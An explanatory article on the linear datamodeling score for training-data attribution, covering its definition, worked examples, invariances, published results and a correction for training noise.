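# The linear datamodeling score for evaluating training-data attribution

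## How the score is computed

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) grades training-data attribution methods on a scale from −1 to 1. These methods estimate how much each training example contributed to some behavior of the trained model, such as its confidence that a certain photograph shows a cat. To compute the LDS, researchers retrain the model many times, each time on a random subset of the data, and check whether the method's estimates correctly rank the resulting models by that behavior. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the score alongside a new attribution method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) described it as a standard metric of the field.

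### Attribution, queries and model outputs

A machine-learning model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or more. Training starts from an initial setting, often random, and changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training examples. All the examples affect the same parameters, so the finished model does not directly show which of them produced a given behaviour. Attribution methods estimate this. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists finding mislabelled examples, selecting training data and copyright compensation among the uses.

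Each attribution concerns one model behaviour, which the researcher specifies by choosing a query and a model output. The query is usually a test example that the model did not train on, and the output is a single number computed from the trained model for that query. For image classifiers, Park and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the model gives that class. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6. For the language model GPT-2, Vary and colleagues took each of 481 documents as a query and used the negative of the model's loss on that document, which is higher when the model gives the text more probability.

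For one query, the method then produces a list of attribution scores, one for each of the n training examples. A positive score means that including the example should raise the model output, and a negative score means that it should lower it. Methods compute these scores differently. Influence functions use the slope and curvature of the loss at the end of training to approximate the effect of removing an example. TracIn adds up products of gradients (the directions in which an example pushes the parameters) at several points saved during training. Representation similarity compares the network's internal encodings of the training example and the query. The LDS takes only the finished lists as input, so these differences don't change how it is calculated.

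The lists have to match results from retrained models. The most direct way to learn what a single example did is to retrain the model without it and compare, which is called leave-one-out retraining. The LDS relies on much larger changes to the data, usually comparing models that were each trained on a different random half of the training set. When the model under study is fine-tuned, "retraining" covers only the fine-tuning. Vary and colleagues, for instance, started every GPT-2 run from the same pretrained model and changed only the fine-tuning text, so their scores cover the influence of that text but not of the original training corpus.

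### The definition

Write τᵢ(q) for the attribution score that a method gives to training example i for query q. Park and colleagues turn such a list into a prediction for any subset S of the training data by adding up the scores of the examples in S:

g(q, S) = Σ τᵢ(q), summed over all i in S

Adding up presumes that the effect of a group is the sum of its members' individual effects, an assumption (additivity) that most attribution methods already make. Now draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M, each containing αn of the n examples. The number α is the subset fraction and lies between 0 and 1. Let f(q, Sⱼ) be the model output for the query after training on subset Sⱼ. The LDS for one query is

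LDS(q) = ρ( [f(q, S₁), …, f(q, S_M)], [g(q, S₁), …, g(q, S_M)] )

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. The LDS of the method is the mean of LDS(q) over all Q queries.

The name comes from work by Ilyas and colleagues (2022), who trained many models on random subsets of the training data and fitted a function that predicts a model output from a list of which examples were present. They called this function a datamodel. A linear datamodel has one weight per training example and predicts by adding up the weights of the examples present, just as g does with attribution scores. The LDS therefore treats attribution scores from any method as the weights of a linear datamodel and evaluates the resulting predictions.

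Spearman correlation measures how well two lists agree in their ordering. Each list of M numbers is replaced by its ranks, from 1 to M, and the correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks. If no two values in a list are equal, there is a shortcut. With dⱼ as the difference between the two ranks of subset j,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dⱼ² / (M(M² − 1))

Identical orderings give 1 and exactly opposite orderings give −1.

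In practice the computation runs as follows. The numbers are those of Park and colleagues' main experiments.

1. Run the attribution method for the full training set, so that every query has one score per training example.
2. Draw M subsets at random, each with αn examples. They drew 100 subsets, each with half of the data.
3. Train new models on each subset, with the architecture and settings of the original. They trained five per subset with different seeds (the settings that fix random choices such as the order of the data), which makes 500 training runs.
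4. For every query and subset, read off the model output and average it over the seeds, so as to reduce the variation that comes from those random choices.
5. For every query and subset, add up the attribution scores of the included examples.
6. For every query, compute the Spearman correlation between the M averaged outputs and the M sums.
7. Average the correlations over the queries. They used 2,000, and attached a 95% interval obtained by repeatedly resampling the subsets.

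Published definitions differ slightly on the fourth step. To keep the notation simple, the formal definition in *TRAK* treats the trained model as if the subset alone determined it, and the paper mentions averaging only when describing its experiments. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) also writes the formula with a single model output per subset. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes the average over seeds in the definition itself. Vary and colleagues do the same, defining the quantity to predict as the expected output over all possible seeds. That version seems the better one to keep in mind, because an attribution method bases its predictions only on the training data and so cannot explain differences between two runs on identical data.

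The method's scores are computed once, in the first step, without using the retrained models, and stay the same for every subset. The retrained models' outputs likewise do not depend on the method being tested. The documentation page quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, which belongs to a software library with ready-made attribution benchmarks, therefore advises users to compute the outputs of the 100 subset models once, store them and reuse them for every method. Such a stored collection is a retraining bank. Building it takes nearly all the computation the LDS requires, so adding another method to a comparison takes little beyond running that method.

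The score is the average of correlations computed separately for each query, so differences in log-odds between queries do not affect it. Some test images are easy and get high log-odds from models trained on almost any half of the data, while others stay near zero or below. If all queries were pooled into one list, a method whose sums happened to be larger for easy images would show a high correlation without containing any information about which training examples matter.

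### A worked example

With a training set of four examples and a subset fraction of one half, there are only six possible subsets, so all of them can be used. (With 50,000 training images, the number of possible subsets has about 15,000 digits, so they must be sampled.) Suppose a method gives the four examples attribution scores of 4, 1, 0 and −2 for one query. The prediction for the subset with examples 1 and 2 is 4 + 1 = 5, the prediction for examples 1 and 3 is 4 + 0 = 4, and so on. Retraining on each pair gives the outputs in the third column.

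| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Retrained output | Rank of sum | Rank of output | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | −1 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | −2 | −0.5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Rank 1 goes to the largest value in each column; ranking from the smallest would lead to the same result. The squared differences add up to 4. With M = 6 the denominator of the formula is 6 × 35 = 210, so

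ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/210 = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886

The LDS for this query is therefore 0.886. The six subsets form 15 pairs, and the method ranks 13 of them in the correct order. It gets two pairs of adjacent subsets wrong, placing {1, 2} above {1, 3} and {1, 4} above {2, 3}, while retraining shows the reverse. A full evaluation repeats the calculation for the remaining queries, each with its own list of scores, and averages the results.

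In a case this small, a much cruder method can also score fairly well by finding only the example that matters most. Suppose it gives example 1 a score of 1 and the rest 0. Its sums are then 1 for the three subsets that contain example 1 and 0 for the other three. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy, here 2 and 5. The shortcut formula does not apply when there are ties, so the score is the ordinary correlation between the ranks, which is 0.68.

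### What leaves the score unchanged

Multiplying the four scores by 10 changes the sums to 50, 40, 20, 10, −10 and −20. Their order is the same, so the LDS is still 0.886. Adding 3 to each of the original scores gives 7, 4, 3 and 1. Every subset contains two examples, so every sum rises by 6, to 11, 10, 8, 7, 5 and 4, and the order is again unchanged. In general, if each score τᵢ becomes aτᵢ + c with a positive a, then each sum g becomes ag + cαn. The order stays the same because a is positive and cαn is the same for every subset.

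Adding a constant to every score preserves the ranking of the subsets only because they are all the same size. If the sizes differed, a positive constant would raise the sums of larger subsets by more. For example, on the original scores, example 1 alone (sum 4) ranks above examples 2 and 3 together (sum 1). After adding 4 to every score, the sums are 8 and 9, and the order flips.

The LDS does not depend on the scale of a method's scores, so constant factors can be dropped. Bae and colleagues' estimate of the effect of removing one example includes a factor of 1/N, where N is the size of the training set. They omit this factor from their influence-function score, which does not change the LDS. Scale independence also lets the LDS compare influence functions with a similarity between internal encodings, which is not measured in log-odds. Vary and colleagues note that an offset specific to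 one run does not affect the LDS either, which helps when averaging over several runs of a method.

The drawback is that the LDS tests ordering but not the size of effects. In the example, the scores predict that replacing example 4 with example 2 in a subset that also contains example 1 will raise the output by 3, but retraining raises it by only 1.1, from 1.0 to 2.1. The method overstates this effect almost threefold, yet this does not lower its LDS. Anyone who needs effects in real units has to calibrate the sums against some retrained outputs first, or use another measure. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes this point about rank correlation in general and measures the error of predicted outputs separately.

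The LDS also does not test whether scores have the right sign. Example 4 is harmful to the query under the original scores, at −2, and mildly helpful under the shifted scores, at 1, but the LDS is identical. Someone who deleted all examples with negative scores would delete example 4 in the first case and nothing in the second. The LDS misses this difference because all subsets have the same size, so including one example always means leaving out another, and the outputs only show how examples compare with each other. Scale and shift can also differ between queries, since each query has its own correlation. A high LDS is therefore no evidence that an example matters more to one query than to another.

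Because Spearman correlation uses ranks, even some uneven changes to the scores leave the LDS unchanged. If the score of example 1 rises from 4 to 100 and the others stay the same, the sums become 101, 100, 98, 1, −1 and −2. Their order is the same as before, so the LDS remains 0.886, but the Pearson correlation between the sums and the outputs falls from 0.96 to 0.77. The choice between the two correlations seems to matter much less in real evaluations than in this toy case. Vary and colleagues computed both for 220 combinations of dataset, method and averaging, and the two differed by about 0.02 at most.

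The LDS also depends only on the rank order of the retrained outputs. When the probability of the correct class rises, the log-odds rise and the loss falls. With one retrained model per subset, log-odds and probability therefore rank the subsets identically, and the loss ranks them in reverse. For fixed attribution scores, the choice among these three outputs would change at most the sign of the LDS. This may not hold when outputs are averaged over seeds, because a subset with a higher average probability can have a lower average log-odds.

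### Reading the values

An LDS of 1 means that, for every query, ranking all M subsets by their sums gives the same order as ranking them by their retrained outputs, even if the predictions don't equal the outputs. Most real evaluations can't reach this score because random variation between training runs disturbs the order of the retrained outputs.

A value of 0 means that the sums carry no information about the ordering, and random attribution scores average 0. With 100 subsets and no true relation, the Spearman correlation for a single query has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an isolated 0.1 or −0.1 can easily be due to chance.

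When the LDS is below 0, subsets with higher predicted outputs tend to have lower actual outputs. A useless method should average near 0 over many queries, so if the average is clearly negative, the first explanation to check is a sign convention. Bae and colleagues define the leave-one-out score as the output without the example minus the output with it, so an example that raises the output gets a negative score, whereas the sums in the LDS need a positive one. Reversing all the signs in the worked example changes the LDS from 0.886 to −0.886, although the scores contain the same information. Using the loss as the model output has a similar effect, since an example that helps the model lowers its loss.

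Published scores are well below 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Park and colleagues reported 0.271 for their own method with 20 trained models, 0.056 for TracIn and 0.037 for influence functions. Their method reached 0.416 on QNLI, a task in which a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question. Later work has obtained similar or somewhat higher scores on other tasks. For example, Vary and colleagues measured 0.464 on GPT-2 for an influence-function method, averaged over ten models. If sums and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, which Vary and colleagues found to be a good approximation, an LDS of 0.271 for a query means that the method orders about 59% of pairs of subsets correctly, and an LDS of 0.416 means about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

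Papers describe the meaning of a high LDS differently. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a score closer to 1 as greater consistency with the true impact of training-data subsets on the model. *LoRIF* (2026), which used 100 subsets of half the data, describes a higher score as better agreement with retrained outputs under the metric's additive prediction. *LoRIF*'s narrower wording is safer because the individual attribution scores can change considerably without changing the LDS.

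The average can also hide differences between queries. A method with an LDS of 0.4 on every query has the same average as one with 0.8 on half the queries and 0 on the rest, but the difference matters to a user who cares about one particular query. For some queries, the LDS may be undefined. If a method gives every training example the same score, all sums are equal, so there is no ordering to compare and the correlation is undefined. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* records such cases as undefined rather than as zeros, which matters for the average when they are common.

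## The case for testing attribution by retraining, and the reservations

Checking attribution scores by retraining a model 500 times takes a lot of computation. Park and colleagues justified it by arguing that an effective attribution method should let its user predict how model outputs change when the training set changes. People rely on such predictions when they delete suspect data because of its attribution scores, or pay a photographer because a model depends on her pictures. These predictions are counterfactual because they concern models that nobody has trained yet, and the direct way to test them is to train those models. Researchers had mostly used other checks before, and Park and colleagues found fault with each.

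### Inspection, leave-one-out effects and auxiliary tasks

The simplest check is to look at the training examples with the highest scores and judge whether they seem relevant. Park and colleagues accept this as a sanity check but call it subjective and often unreliable. Their experiment with CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, shows that the training examples most similar to an input can have less influence on the model's output than other examples do. For a picture captioned as a couple of animals walking around the grass, the nearest training examples by CLIP's own similarity measure all showed giraffes. The examples that TRAK scored highest had captions containing "a couple of animals", and some showed no giraffe at all. A person might judge the giraffe pictures more relevant. But when the researchers removed the 400 top-ranked examples for each of 100 image–caption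 pairs and retrained, the normalised similarity between image and caption fell by 0.36 with TRAK's choices and by 0.11 with the nearest neighbours.

Another option is to treat leave-one-out effects as the true values and measure how closely the attribution scores match them. For CIFAR-10 this takes 50,000 retrainings, one per training image, before any averaging over seeds. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding an example over all possible smaller training sets, require even more. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, state that calculating them exactly takes 2ⁿ training runs for n examples. Leave-one-out effects are also noisy, because removing one example among thousands barely changes the output. *RL-IF* (2026) studied attribution in online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from records of its own attempts at a task. Because single records had an extremely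 low signal-to-noise ratio, the evaluation added the LDS, with 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each.

Training on random halves of the data gives a much stronger signal than removing one image. If the effects of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were additive, equal in size and random in sign, the outputs of models trained on random halves would have a standard deviation about 112 times the effect of one image. Each retrained model also provides information about every training example and every query.

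Researchers have also judged attribution methods by how well they help with another task, such as finding mislabelled examples. Park and colleagues consider this a useful proxy but worry that the results depend too much on the details of the task. Their example is a fact-tracing benchmark, in which a language model learns facts from short texts and the attribution method must find the texts that state them. The benchmark measures success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a correct text always comes first. BM25, a text-search formula that doesn't use the trained model, scored 0.77, while TRAK scored 0.42 and TracIn 0.09. But retraining the model without TRAK's top texts reduced its accuracy on the facts by 34%, more than twice the reduction from retraining without BM25's top texts.

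This experiment covered only 50 queries and was run by TRAK's developers, but one of its findings doesn't depend on how good TRAK is. Removing the texts that the benchmark lists as correct also lowered accuracy less than half as much as removing the texts TRAK selected. The model had evidently learned much of what it needed from other texts, so the benchmark's list was a poor guide to what caused the model's answers.

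Both of these removal experiments are counterfactual tests that don't involve the LDS. But they need new training runs for each method and each query or group of queries, and they check only the top of each list. The LDS uses the same random subsets for every method and uses all n scores in its predictions.

### The datamodel regression as an oracle

If the goal is to predict the outputs of retrained models, an obvious approach is to retrain many models and fit a predictor to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with the linear datamodels that gave the LDS its name. For each query, they chose the weights wᵢ that minimise, over m random subsets,

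(1/m) Σⱼ ( Σ wᵢ − f(q, Sⱼ) )² + κ Σ |wᵢ|

where the inner sum in the first term covers the examples in Sⱼ and the last sum covers all n examples. (A constant term, omitted here, sets the overall level.) The first part is the mean squared error of the additive prediction. The second is an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of every weight and so drives many weights to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues added it because they expected the prediction for any one image to depend on only some of the training images. They set its strength, κ, separately for each query by testing the fit on models held back for this purpose.

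The regression for one CIFAR-10 query has 50,000 weights. To estimate them, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of the data. Each took 17 seconds to train on one GPU, so a machine with eight GPUs could train about 40,000 a day and the whole set in roughly a week. They used the same models for all queries. With the fitted weights, they showed that for about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images was enough to make the model misclassify the image.

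Park and colleagues call this approach an "oracle" of sorts for attribution, because the regression optimises almost exactly what the LDS measures, which is how well additive scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets. With unlimited retraining and no penalty, least squares finds the additive predictor with the highest possible Pearson correlation with the output. The LDS uses Spearman correlation, but the two hardly differ in real evaluations, so no other list of scores could do much better at the same subset fraction. The evaluation has to use subsets that were not used to fit the regression, because a regression with 50,000 weights can fit the outputs for 100 subsets perfectly and still fail to predict the outputs for new ones.

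### The 2023 results

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approach the oracle's accuracy with far fewer models. It treats a trained network's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. It represents each training example by its gradient, which a random projection shrinks from millions of numbers to a few thousand. The simplified classifier is a logistic regression, for which statisticians have long had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. TRAK applies a version of that formula, averages over several models trained on random subsets and, for some datasets, sets the smallest scores to zero.

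The essential part of the formula seems to be a matrix that corrects for overlap between the gradients of different examples. On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, removing the matrix cut the LDS from 0.499 to 0.056.

The table gives the LDS that Park and colleagues reported in 2023. The number in parentheses is how many trained models were used to compute each method's scores. QNLI is the question-answering task described above, and ImageNet contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

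| Dataset | TRAK | Datamodels | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) |

The oracle does worse than TRAK in every row because it was fitted to too few retrained models. On CIFAR-10, the regression had to estimate 50,000 weights from 5,000 outputs, so infinitely many sets of weights would have fitted the data equally well.

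A rough calculation shows how accuracy depends on the number of models trained. The simplest estimate of an example's weight is the average output of the models trained with it minus the average output of those trained without it. If effects are additive and there is no training noise, sums of these estimates have a correlation of about 1/√(1 + n/m) with the outputs of new models trained on random halves of the data, where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of models used for the estimates. For n = 50,000, the correlation is 0.30 with 5,000 models and 0.93 with 300,000. Training noise lowers both figures, but the ℓ1 penalty can recover some of the lost accuracy if most true weights are close to zero.

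TRAK gets more information from each trained network than the datamodel regression does, because it takes a gradient for every training example as well as an output for each query. Park and colleagues note that datamodels can overtake TRAK when given more computation, so the comparison is about how much computation each method needs. On CIFAR-10, TRAK took 20 minutes on one GPU and datamodels took 2,500. On QNLI, TRAK took 640 minutes and datamodels took 176,000.

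The low scores of TracIn and influence functions call for more caution, because the table compares methods using different numbers of models. The ImageNet row compares TRAK with 100 models to TracIn with one. This difference doesn't fully explain TRAK's lead, since on CIFAR-2 TRAK scored 0.096 with one model and TracIn scored 0.056 with 100. But the influence functions used only the last layer of each network, because including more layers made the computation diverge or run out of memory. TRAK also had an advantage because its developers designed it to optimise the LDS and trained its models on random subsets like those in the evaluation. The 0.037 for influence functions on CIFAR-10 is best read as a result for one early implementation, and later ones have done much better.

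### Results from 2025 and 2026

Vary and colleagues obtained their 0.464 on GPT-2 with EK-FAC, a way of computing influence functions that approximates the curvature of the loss layer by layer, which makes it practical to include most of a network. They used random halves of the training data and five seeds per subset, much as in the 2023 protocol. An earlier evaluation of the same setup had given 0.468. The 0.464 is higher than any score in the table, but it comes from a different task, so it doesn't show that EK-FAC is better than TRAK.

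In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) reported much higher scores from a different kind of test, with an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Their method, also called MAGIC, works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in the weight of each training example. Under the same conditions, existing methods reached about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B.

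Those conditions were easier in two respects. Each subset left out only 1% of the training data, and a straight-line extrapolation from the full dataset is accurate for changes that small. MAGIC's score fell when the researchers removed 20%. They also fixed every random choice, including the initial weights and the order of the data, so that only the removed examples could make two runs differ. The gap between the 0.96 and the 0.271 that TRAK scored in 2023 on the same kind of network therefore doesn't measure two years of progress.

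Ilyas and Engstrom defend fixed seeds as the right choice for many users. They split the squared error of a prediction into a part that a better method could remove and an irreducible part caused by training randomness. The conventional LDS tests predictions about the average model that a training procedure would produce. Someone who wants to know why a particular deployed model gave a certain answer is asking about a single run, and fixing the seeds makes the random part zero. In one sense, predicting a single run is the harder problem, because averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would give perfect predictions of the average, but the reverse doesn't hold. Methods that estimate average behaviour, as TRAK does, are probably at a disadvantage in a test with fixed seeds.

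MAGIC needs a separate pass back through training for every query, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. On CIFAR-10, this is about 15 minutes of GPU time per query, or 500 hours for the 2,000 queries of the 2023 evaluation. MAGIC also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data weights have smooth effects, and some standard procedures have to be modified to meet this requirement.

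Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2 using 50 queries and 400 retrained models, with a fine-tuning recipe based on that of Ilyas and Engstrom. MAGIC scored 0.983. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC's backward pass by dividing training into a few segments, scored 0.387. EK-FAC scored 0.257, and TrackStar, a version of influence functions that compresses the gradients to save storage, scored 0.184. The methods that follow the actual training run more closely scored higher, and Quirke and colleagues advise users to choose the method nearest to MAGIC that they have the resources to run.

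EK-FAC scored 0.257 on GPT-2 in this evaluation and 0.464 in Vary and colleagues' evaluation. That gap is larger than the one between EK-FAC and SOURCE in this evaluation. Both groups fine-tuned the model on text from WikiText, but their protocols differed in several ways, so the gap has no single obvious cause. The difference is a good reason to compare LDS values only within one evaluation.

### Reservations about the score

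Most critics accept that attribution should predict the results of retraining, but question how well the LDS measures this. Vary and colleagues object that reported values mix a method's errors with training noise, which pulls the correlation towards zero no matter how many subsets the evaluator draws. They propose a correction.

Retraining on random halves of the training set may also be the wrong test for someone who plans to remove a few hundred examples. Park and colleagues themselves suggested that a method could be overfitted to one subset fraction, and Ilyas and colleagues found that the fraction that gives the most useful datamodels can vary by setting.

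*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* argues that summing individual scores can discard joint effects of training examples that a nonlinear datamodel would capture.

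## Training noise and the highest reachable score

Two networks trained on the same 25,000 photographs usually end up different because their initial weights differ, they see the images in different orders, and many training procedures flip or shift the images at random. No attribution method can predict these differences from the data, so if they remain in the retrained outputs, even a perfect method scores below 1. Vary and colleagues worked out how far below 1 it scores and how to correct for this.

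### The attenuation formula

For one query, they write the output of a retrained model as a sum of two parts:

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

Here S is the training subset, and ξ stands for all the random choices in the training run. F(S) is the expected output, the average over infinitely many retrainings on S. The remainder, ε, is the training noise, which averages zero on every subset by the definition of F.

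Suppose the expected log-odds for a cat photograph are 2.0 after training on subset A and 1.7 after training on subset B. One run on each might give 1.6 and 2.3. A method that correctly ranked A above B would then lose credit for a correct prediction. How often this happens depends on two variances. The signal variance σ_F² measures how much the expected output changes from subset to subset, and the noise variance σ_ε² measures how much single runs scatter around it. Their ratio is the noise-to-signal ratio:

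λ = σ_ε² / σ_F²

Averaging R independent retrainings on each subset divides the noise variance by R. The averaged outputs therefore have a variance of σ_F² + σ_ε²/R across subsets. Their covariance with the attribution sums g(S) stays the same as if there were no noise, because the noise averages zero on every subset and so has no connection with the sums. A Pearson correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the noise has changed only one of these three quantities. If ρ is the correlation between the sums and the expected outputs, then

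observed correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation, which Charles Spearman described in 1904. The derivation assumes that the evaluation runs use different seeds from the models used to compute the attribution scores, which is easy to arrange. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, and the noise may be larger on some subsets than on others.

The number of subsets, M, doesn't appear in the formula, so an evaluation with 10,000 subsets and one seed for each would give a very precise estimate of a correlation that is still attenuated. The usual 95% intervals come from resampling the subsets, so they don't account for the attenuation. Averaging over more queries doesn't help either, because the noise pulls the correlation towards zero for every query. Bae and colleagues found that the scores of TRAK, influence functions and their own method, SOURCE, rose when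 they retrained more often on each subset, so they chose the largest R that their computing budget allowed.

### The noise ceiling

A perfect predictor of the expected output has ρ = 1. Putting this into the formula gives the noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any method can be expected to reach under a given protocol:

noise ceiling = 1 / √(1 + λ/R)

To estimate λ, Vary and colleagues built three retraining banks, each with far more seeds per subset than a normal evaluation uses. All three use random halves of the training data. The CIFAR-10 bank contains 12,000 trained models, and the other two contain 8,000 each.

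| Data and model | Subsets | Seeds per subset | Queries | Median λ | Ceiling, R = 1 | Ceiling, R = 5 | Ceiling, R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 | 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.995 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

ResNet-9 is a small image classifier and BERT is a language model. The values of λ are Vary and colleagues' estimates, and the ceilings are calculated from them. For CIFAR-10 with five seeds, the ceiling is 1/√(1 + 3.43/5) = 1/√1.686 = 0.77. Since λ is a median over queries, half of the queries have a lower ceiling than the table gives, and the average ceiling may differ somewhat from the one at the median. The table's ceilings are Pearson correlations; converted to Spearman correlations, the three for CIFAR-10 become about 0.46, 0.75 and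 0.92.

On CIFAR-10, random choices in training affect a typical output more than the choice of which half of the data to train on. The choice of half explains 23% of the variance in outputs with one run per subset, and 59% when outputs are averaged over five runs.

The language models are much less noisy, probably because they don't start from scratch. Every GPT-2 run began with the same pretrained weights, and the seed changed only the order of the texts and the dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training). The image classifiers started from random weights and trained for 24 passes through the data, with random flips, shifts and blanked-out patches applied to the images. But Vary and colleagues didn't test these factors separately, and the three tasks differ in other ways too.

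The ceiling changes how published scores compare. With five seeds per subset, Park and colleagues reported 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI. Correcting both with the median λ from the matching bank gives roughly 0.35 and 0.42. Training noise, rather than TRAK, would then account for about half of the apparent gap between the two tasks. This is a rough estimate, since Park and colleagues used their own retrained models and a single λ can't represent all queries.

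Comparisons between methods on the same bank are more reliable. For any one query, the noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Averaging over queries can still favour one method slightly, because a method that does best on the noisiest queries loses more than one that does best on the others.

Training noise also makes datamodels harder to fit. If effects are additive and each retrained model contributes a single noisy output, the simple difference-of-means estimate described earlier has a correlation of about 1/√(1 + n(1 + λ)/m) with the expected outputs, where n is the number of training examples and m is the number of models used for fitting. With 50,000 examples, raising λ from 0 (no training noise) to 3.43 lowers the correlation from 0.30 to 0.15 for 5,000 models and from 0.93 to 0.76 for 300,000. Evaluating with five seeds would multiply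 the lower figures by a further 0.77.

### Correcting for the noise

Training more models per subset reduces the noise directly, but it takes a lot of compute. With 20 seeds per subset, the highest reachable score on CIFAR-10 is still only 0.92, and 100 subsets require 2,000 training runs. Vary and colleagues instead estimate how much variance the noise adds and subtract it. For one query, the correction works as follows.

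1. Train at least two models on each subset with different seeds, and record the model output of each.
2. For each subset, compute the mean of its outputs and their sample variance (the sum of squared deviations from the mean, divided by R − 1).
3. Average these sample variances over all subsets. The result estimates σ_ε².
4. Compute the variance of the subset means and subtract the estimate of σ_ε² divided by R. What remains estimates σ_F².
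5. Divide the covariance between the attribution sums and the subset means by the standard deviation of the sums and by the estimate of σ_F. This gives the corrected Pearson correlation.
6. Convert it to a Spearman correlation with the formula (6/π) · arcsin(ρ/2).

At least two seeds are necessary because a single run on each subset does not show how much the output would change in another run.

A small invented example has four subsets and two seeds.

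| Subset | Output, seed 1 | Output, seed 2 | Mean | Variance between seeds | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 3 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 1 |
| C | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average variance between seeds is 0.225. The four means have a variance of 0.527, and subtracting 0.225/2 leaves 0.414 for the signal. The estimated λ is therefore 0.225/0.414, or 0.54. The ordinary Pearson correlation between the means and the sums is 0.82, and replacing 0.527 with 0.414 raises it to 0.92. Converting this to a Spearman correlation also gives 0.92 to two decimals.

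With so few subsets, the estimates would be very unstable. If the subtraction leaves a negative signal variance, the algorithm returns 0. It also clips results to the range from −1 to 1. In their experiments, Vary and colleagues also capped the subtraction at three quarters of the observed variance. This cap prevents enormous corrections for queries with almost no signal, but it leaves some attenuation when λ/R is above 3, which for two seeds means a λ above 6.

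For the GPT-2 bank, Vary and colleagues also subtracted each seed's average output over all subsets before they estimated σ_ε². This bank reused each seed for all 400 subsets, whereas the other two banks used a fresh seed for every run. A particular seed might raise the output for a document by the same amount on every subset. Such an offset doesn't change how the subsets rank, so it shouldn't count as noise.

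The same estimates can also predict the uncorrected score that an ordinary evaluation with more seeds would give. This helps when comparing with published results, most of which are lowered by the noise in their own protocols. Dividing the corrected Pearson correlation by √(1 + λ/5) gives the five-seed value, which can then be converted to the score. In the invented example, the five-seed Pearson correlation would be about 0.88.

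With two seeds per subset, this prediction matched the accuracy of ordinary five-seed averaging with 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings, depending on the dataset and the attribution method. For GPT-2, the factor was between 2.3 and 3.3. If the number of subsets stays the same, using two seeds instead of the standard five cuts the number of training runs by a factor of 2.5, so a typical evaluation would need around 200 runs instead of 500.

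The advantage is larger for someone who wants the score without any noise. As Vary and colleagues used more retrainings, the error of plain averaging stopped falling at about the level that the attenuation formula predicts, while the error of the corrected score kept falling. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two seeds left much less bias than plain averaging over 20. They also proved bounds on the error for a total of N retrainings. Even with a well-chosen number of seeds, the bound for plain averaging shrinks only as N^(−1/3), compared with N^(−1/2) for the corrected score. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes 1,000 times as many retrainings with plain averaging and 100 times as many with the correction.

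The evidence for the five-seed prediction is stronger than the evidence for the noise-free score. Vary and colleagues checked the five-seed prediction against a score they measured directly with separate seeds. Nobody can measure the noise-free score directly, so they compared the corrected estimate with another corrected estimate, which used all the subsets and separate seeds. This comparison would not reveal a flaw in the correction itself, because the flaw would affect both estimates.

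### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

The formula for the Spearman correlation in the last step is exact only if the attribution sums and the outputs follow a joint normal distribution. An approximately normal distribution is plausible but not guaranteed, because both quantities depend on many training examples, each of which may or may not be in the subset.

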